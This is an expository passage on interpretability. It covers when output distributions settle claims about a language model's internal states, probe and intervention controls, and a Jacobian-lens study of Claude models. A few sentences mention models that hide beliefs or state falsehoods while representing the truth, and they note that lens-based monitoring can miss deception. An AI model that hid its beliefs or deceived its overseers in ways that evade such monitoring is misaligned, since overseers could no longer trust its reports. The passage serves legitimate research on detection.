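The equivalent for a language model is a table that lists the model's output distribution for every prompt. It would match the model on every measure computed from outputs. The table would be too large to build or to fit inside any real model, because a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens allows about 10⁸⁰ different prompts of just 16 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. But this argument relies on the model's size, which is a fact about its machinery rather than its outputs, and it doesn't rule out a large collection of memorised shortcuts that each cover many prompts.

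### What equal and nearly equal distributions determine

Outputs closely constrain one part of a model, the hidden state at its last layer. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies models that compute a vector f(x) for each prompt x and a vector g(y) for each token y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Language models have this form, with f(x) as the last hidden state.

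Suppose two such models use vectors of the same length and give identical distributions after every prompt. If one of them also meets a diversity condition, then

f(x) = A f′(x)

for every prompt, where A is a fixed invertible matrix. The diversity condition requires both the prompt vectors and the token vectors, measured from a reference point, to span the whole space. This is easy to meet when a model has far more tokens than vector entries, as GPT-2 does. It follows that if a linear probe can read a property from the last layer of one model, a suitably adjusted probe can read it from the last layer of the other.

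This doesn't contradict Block's argument. The theorem allows f to be any function, so it also covers a table that stores the vector f(x) for every prompt. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending the result to earlier layers as an open problem.

In practice, two separately trained models never have exactly the same distributions, and a small KL divergence guarantees much less than identical distributions would. The same paper proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small average KL divergence even though their last-layer vectors are far from any linear transformation of each other. In the models it constructs, every prompt has one clearly most probable token. The second model rearranges the token vectors so that different tokens become neighbours, and moves each prompt vector along with its most probable token. Lengthening the token vectors then pushes the top token's probability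 towards 1 in both models, so the KL divergence approaches zero, but the prompt vectors do not change.

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of prompt vectors (1 = perfect) | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.3176 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.3171 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.3172 |

KL divergence can be small even when two models give unlikely tokens very different log-probabilities, because it weights each token by its probability. Suppose two models give nearly all the probability to "Yes". The first gives "cat" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "dog" 10⁻¹², and the second gives them the reverse. The KL divergence is only 0.0018 nats, although the log-probabilities of "cat" and "dog" each differ by 18.4 nats between the models.

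The paper also compares two image classifiers trained in the same way, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the representations of trucks lay between those of cars and ships; in the other, they lay between those of cars and horses. The linear similarity of the two classifiers' vectors was 0.55. This pair shows that models can perform equally well with different representations. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is too large to show that representations can also differ this much when the divergence is small.

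Two models that are close enough in the log-likelihood variance distance, shown in the last column of the table, do have similar representations. This distance compares log-probabilities after scaling them by how much they vary, so improbable tokens count as much as probable ones. If the distance is at most ε and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector. This bound is loose. The dissimilarity is at most about 1 anyway, so for a model with 4,096 entries the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.00012.

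A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure. The logit distance is the root mean square distance between the two models' token scores before the softmax, with each model's scores centred on zero. A small logit distance also guarantees similar last-layer representations. KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some value τ in either model. The limit is then

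(logit distance)² ≤ [4 (ln τ)² / τ] × KL.

With 100,277 tokens, τ can be at most 1/100,277, so the factor in brackets is at least 53 million. If only one of the two models meets the condition on τ, a similar but weaker bound holds. Switching to the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't improve how the bound depends on τ.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train one model to reproduce another's output distributions. In the paper's image experiments, a model trained to minimise KL divergence lost concepts that linear probes could read in the original, while training on logit distance preserved them better. Findings about a model's internals may therefore not hold for a distilled copy, even if its outputs are nearly the same.

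These theorems compare two models, while most studies of output distributions compare one model's outputs after two prompts. In those studies too, the divergence can be small even when the model's internal states differ. Li and colleagues note that it is zero if the hidden states differ only in a direction that has no effect on the output step. It is also tiny when the model is nearly certain. Changing the log-odds by 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.12 nats if the probability was 0.50, but less than 0.0001 nats if it was 0.9999.

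### If dispositions are all there is

Differences in internal machinery matter only to claims about that machinery, and some philosophers deny that claims about belief are of this kind. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle treats believing something largely as being disposed to say and do certain things. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by attributing them to it. On a strict version of either view, two systems that would behave alike in all circumstances have the same beliefs, whatever happens inside them. Someone who holds such a view can accept that Block's machine would have beliefs, or reply that our concept of belief doesn't have to cover a machine that nobody could build.

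Even on this reply, a small output study isn't sufficient, because a disposition includes everything a system would do and a study observes only a few cases. In the example with x and y, the two prompts leave the model with different dispositions, and reading only the first token misses the difference. Internal evidence can also help predict what a model will do in untested conditions, so it is useful even to someone who thinks belief consists only of dispositions.

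On both views, outputs can show that a model has a concept in the functional sense, or that its answers track the truth over the range of cases tested. Someone who thinks machinery matters will add only that outputs don't show whether one representation produces all these answers. On both views, outputs can't establish a self-index, because it is by definition a difference between internal states, nor can they establish an intention defined as a state fixed in advance. A dispositional view could instead define an intention as a tendency to reach the same result by different means, which outputs can test.

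Accounts that define belief as dispositions to behave differ most from accounts based on internal processing when a model supposedly hides a belief in every possible circumstance. On the dispositional account, the model doesn't have the belief, because no behaviour would ever express it. If belief depends on internal processing, the model could have the belief, but only internal evidence could reveal it.

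### Controls for probes and interventions

Probes can show that information is present in a model's activations when its outputs don't reveal it. But a probe is also a trained model, and it may have learned the answers from its training labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then train the probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

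For a truth probe, the experimenter could give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city. If the probe reaches 95 percent accuracy on real truth values and 92 percent on the random labels, using new statements about the same cities, its selectivity is only 3 points, and most of its accuracy could come from memorising cities. If it scored 55 percent on the random labels, this explanation would be much less plausible. In a related control on another process, Shai and colleagues kept the same set of belief states but assigned them to the wrong inputs. The fitted map then sent every activation to the centre.

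A second control runs the same analysis on a network with random parameters. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into many separate features) and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks that have never been trained. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analyses identified brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

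Probes can succeed even on an untrained network. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues already holds for random parameters, so a sufficiently powerful probe can use the differences between hidden states to recover facts about the prompt. How much the probe improves between the untrained and the trained network is a better measure of what the model has learned than the probe's success alone. In the main experiment by Shai and colleagues, the belief states became readable gradually during training.

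Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is available in the activations, and probes for truth have often failed on new kinds of statements. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to edit the activations. A change in the output proves little by itself, because a large enough edit in almost any direction will change something. Researchers usually control for this by making edits of the same size in random directions, as in the experiments that removed the self-index or patched a stored request. The researcher should also check that the model's unrelated abilities are intact, since an edit may damage the model.

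An edit can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use the edited direction, because the edit may change an activation in a later layer that the model does use. To test for this, the researcher can hold the suspected activation at its original value while making the edit. If the effect disappears, it depended on that activation.

### Combining identification, causal role and reuse

*J-Space* (2026), an article by a member of the Hugging Face community, lists what evidence for an internal representation should include: a way to identify it, evidence that it plays a causal role, and evidence that the same representation is used across different contexts and operations. It discusses *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers that tests all of these. The study examines several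 Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

To identify representations, they use a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they compute how a small change in the activations would change the final hidden state at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J. For an activation h, the lens then scores every token by

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

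where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix that normally turns the last hidden state into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

The lens shows content that doesn't appear in the output distribution. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top token was "orange" in a range of layers, and only the final layers switched to the rest of the word. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared.

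To test whether the concepts shown by the lens affect the model's answers, the researchers used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they exchanged the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate step produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

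The "spider" direction might already contain the answer "8", and then the swap would not be evidence of an intermediate step. So the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17 percent of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer.

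In another experiment, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. They split this representation into a part the lens can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the first part at its original values. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the part the lens can express.

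To test reuse, they made the same swap in prompts about different facts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the lens may find the wrong directions for them.

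For anyone using probes, the most instructive test used a passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Results were similar across eight passages. A representation can therefore be equally readable in two tasks but affect the answer in only one.

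The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many separate processes. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Their results support the narrower claim that Claude models hold some concepts in a form that affects what they report and how they reason. Part of the link between these concepts and the models' reports follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on later output. The Spanish test and the swaps across questions are better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee their results.

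The researchers also list several limits of the lens. It has directions only for concepts that a single token can name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. Some of its readings make no sense to people, and it finds little in the first third of the layers, perhaps because it can't read those layers. The absence of a word such as "deceive" from the readings is therefore not evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone. The researchers don't claim that monitoring these representations is sufficient for safety.

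The main results come from a company studying its own models, but the researchers have released code and a version of the lens for open models. *J-Space* applied this version to a small Gemma model and found "spiders" ranked first in three middle layers after a prompt about the animal that spins webs. This is a single example without an intervention, so it illustrates the method but doesn't replicate the causal findings.

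### When an output study is enough

If two systems could give the same output distribution after every possible prompt while a claim is true of one and false of the other, outputs cannot settle that claim.

An output study is enough in principle to answer a question if the answer must be the same for any two systems with the same outputs. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a model gives men and women different diagnoses more often than rewording would explain. This depends only on the model's outputs, so inspecting activations isn't necessary. The researcher needs complete replies, matched paraphrases and enough cases to support the range of the claim.

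If the claim could differ between the two systems, it requires internal evidence. Claims that a model stores a plan, uses a certain representation, or represents the truth while stating a falsehood are usually of this kind. A suitable study would:

1. identify the proposed state with a probe or lens, and run the same analysis with random labels and on an untrained network
2. edit the state and check that the output changes as predicted, while edits of the same size in random directions do not have this effect
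3. repeat the edit in tasks that should depend on the state and in tasks that should not

The third step can be shorter for a claim about a single task, but a claim about a general concept or belief needs the full step, because a state that affects only one kind of question could be a shortcut specific to that kind.

A model may represent a difference even when the divergence is no larger than the paraphrase baseline, as the gender swaps illustrated. It may also do so when a probe finds nothing, because the information may be spread across layers or stored in a form that the probe can't read.

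Researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface usually can't take any of these steps. They can still make claims about its behaviour. For example, they could report how often the model's lines still end in the right rhyme after someone replaces the first half of the line, instead of reporting that the model chooses its rhymes in advance.
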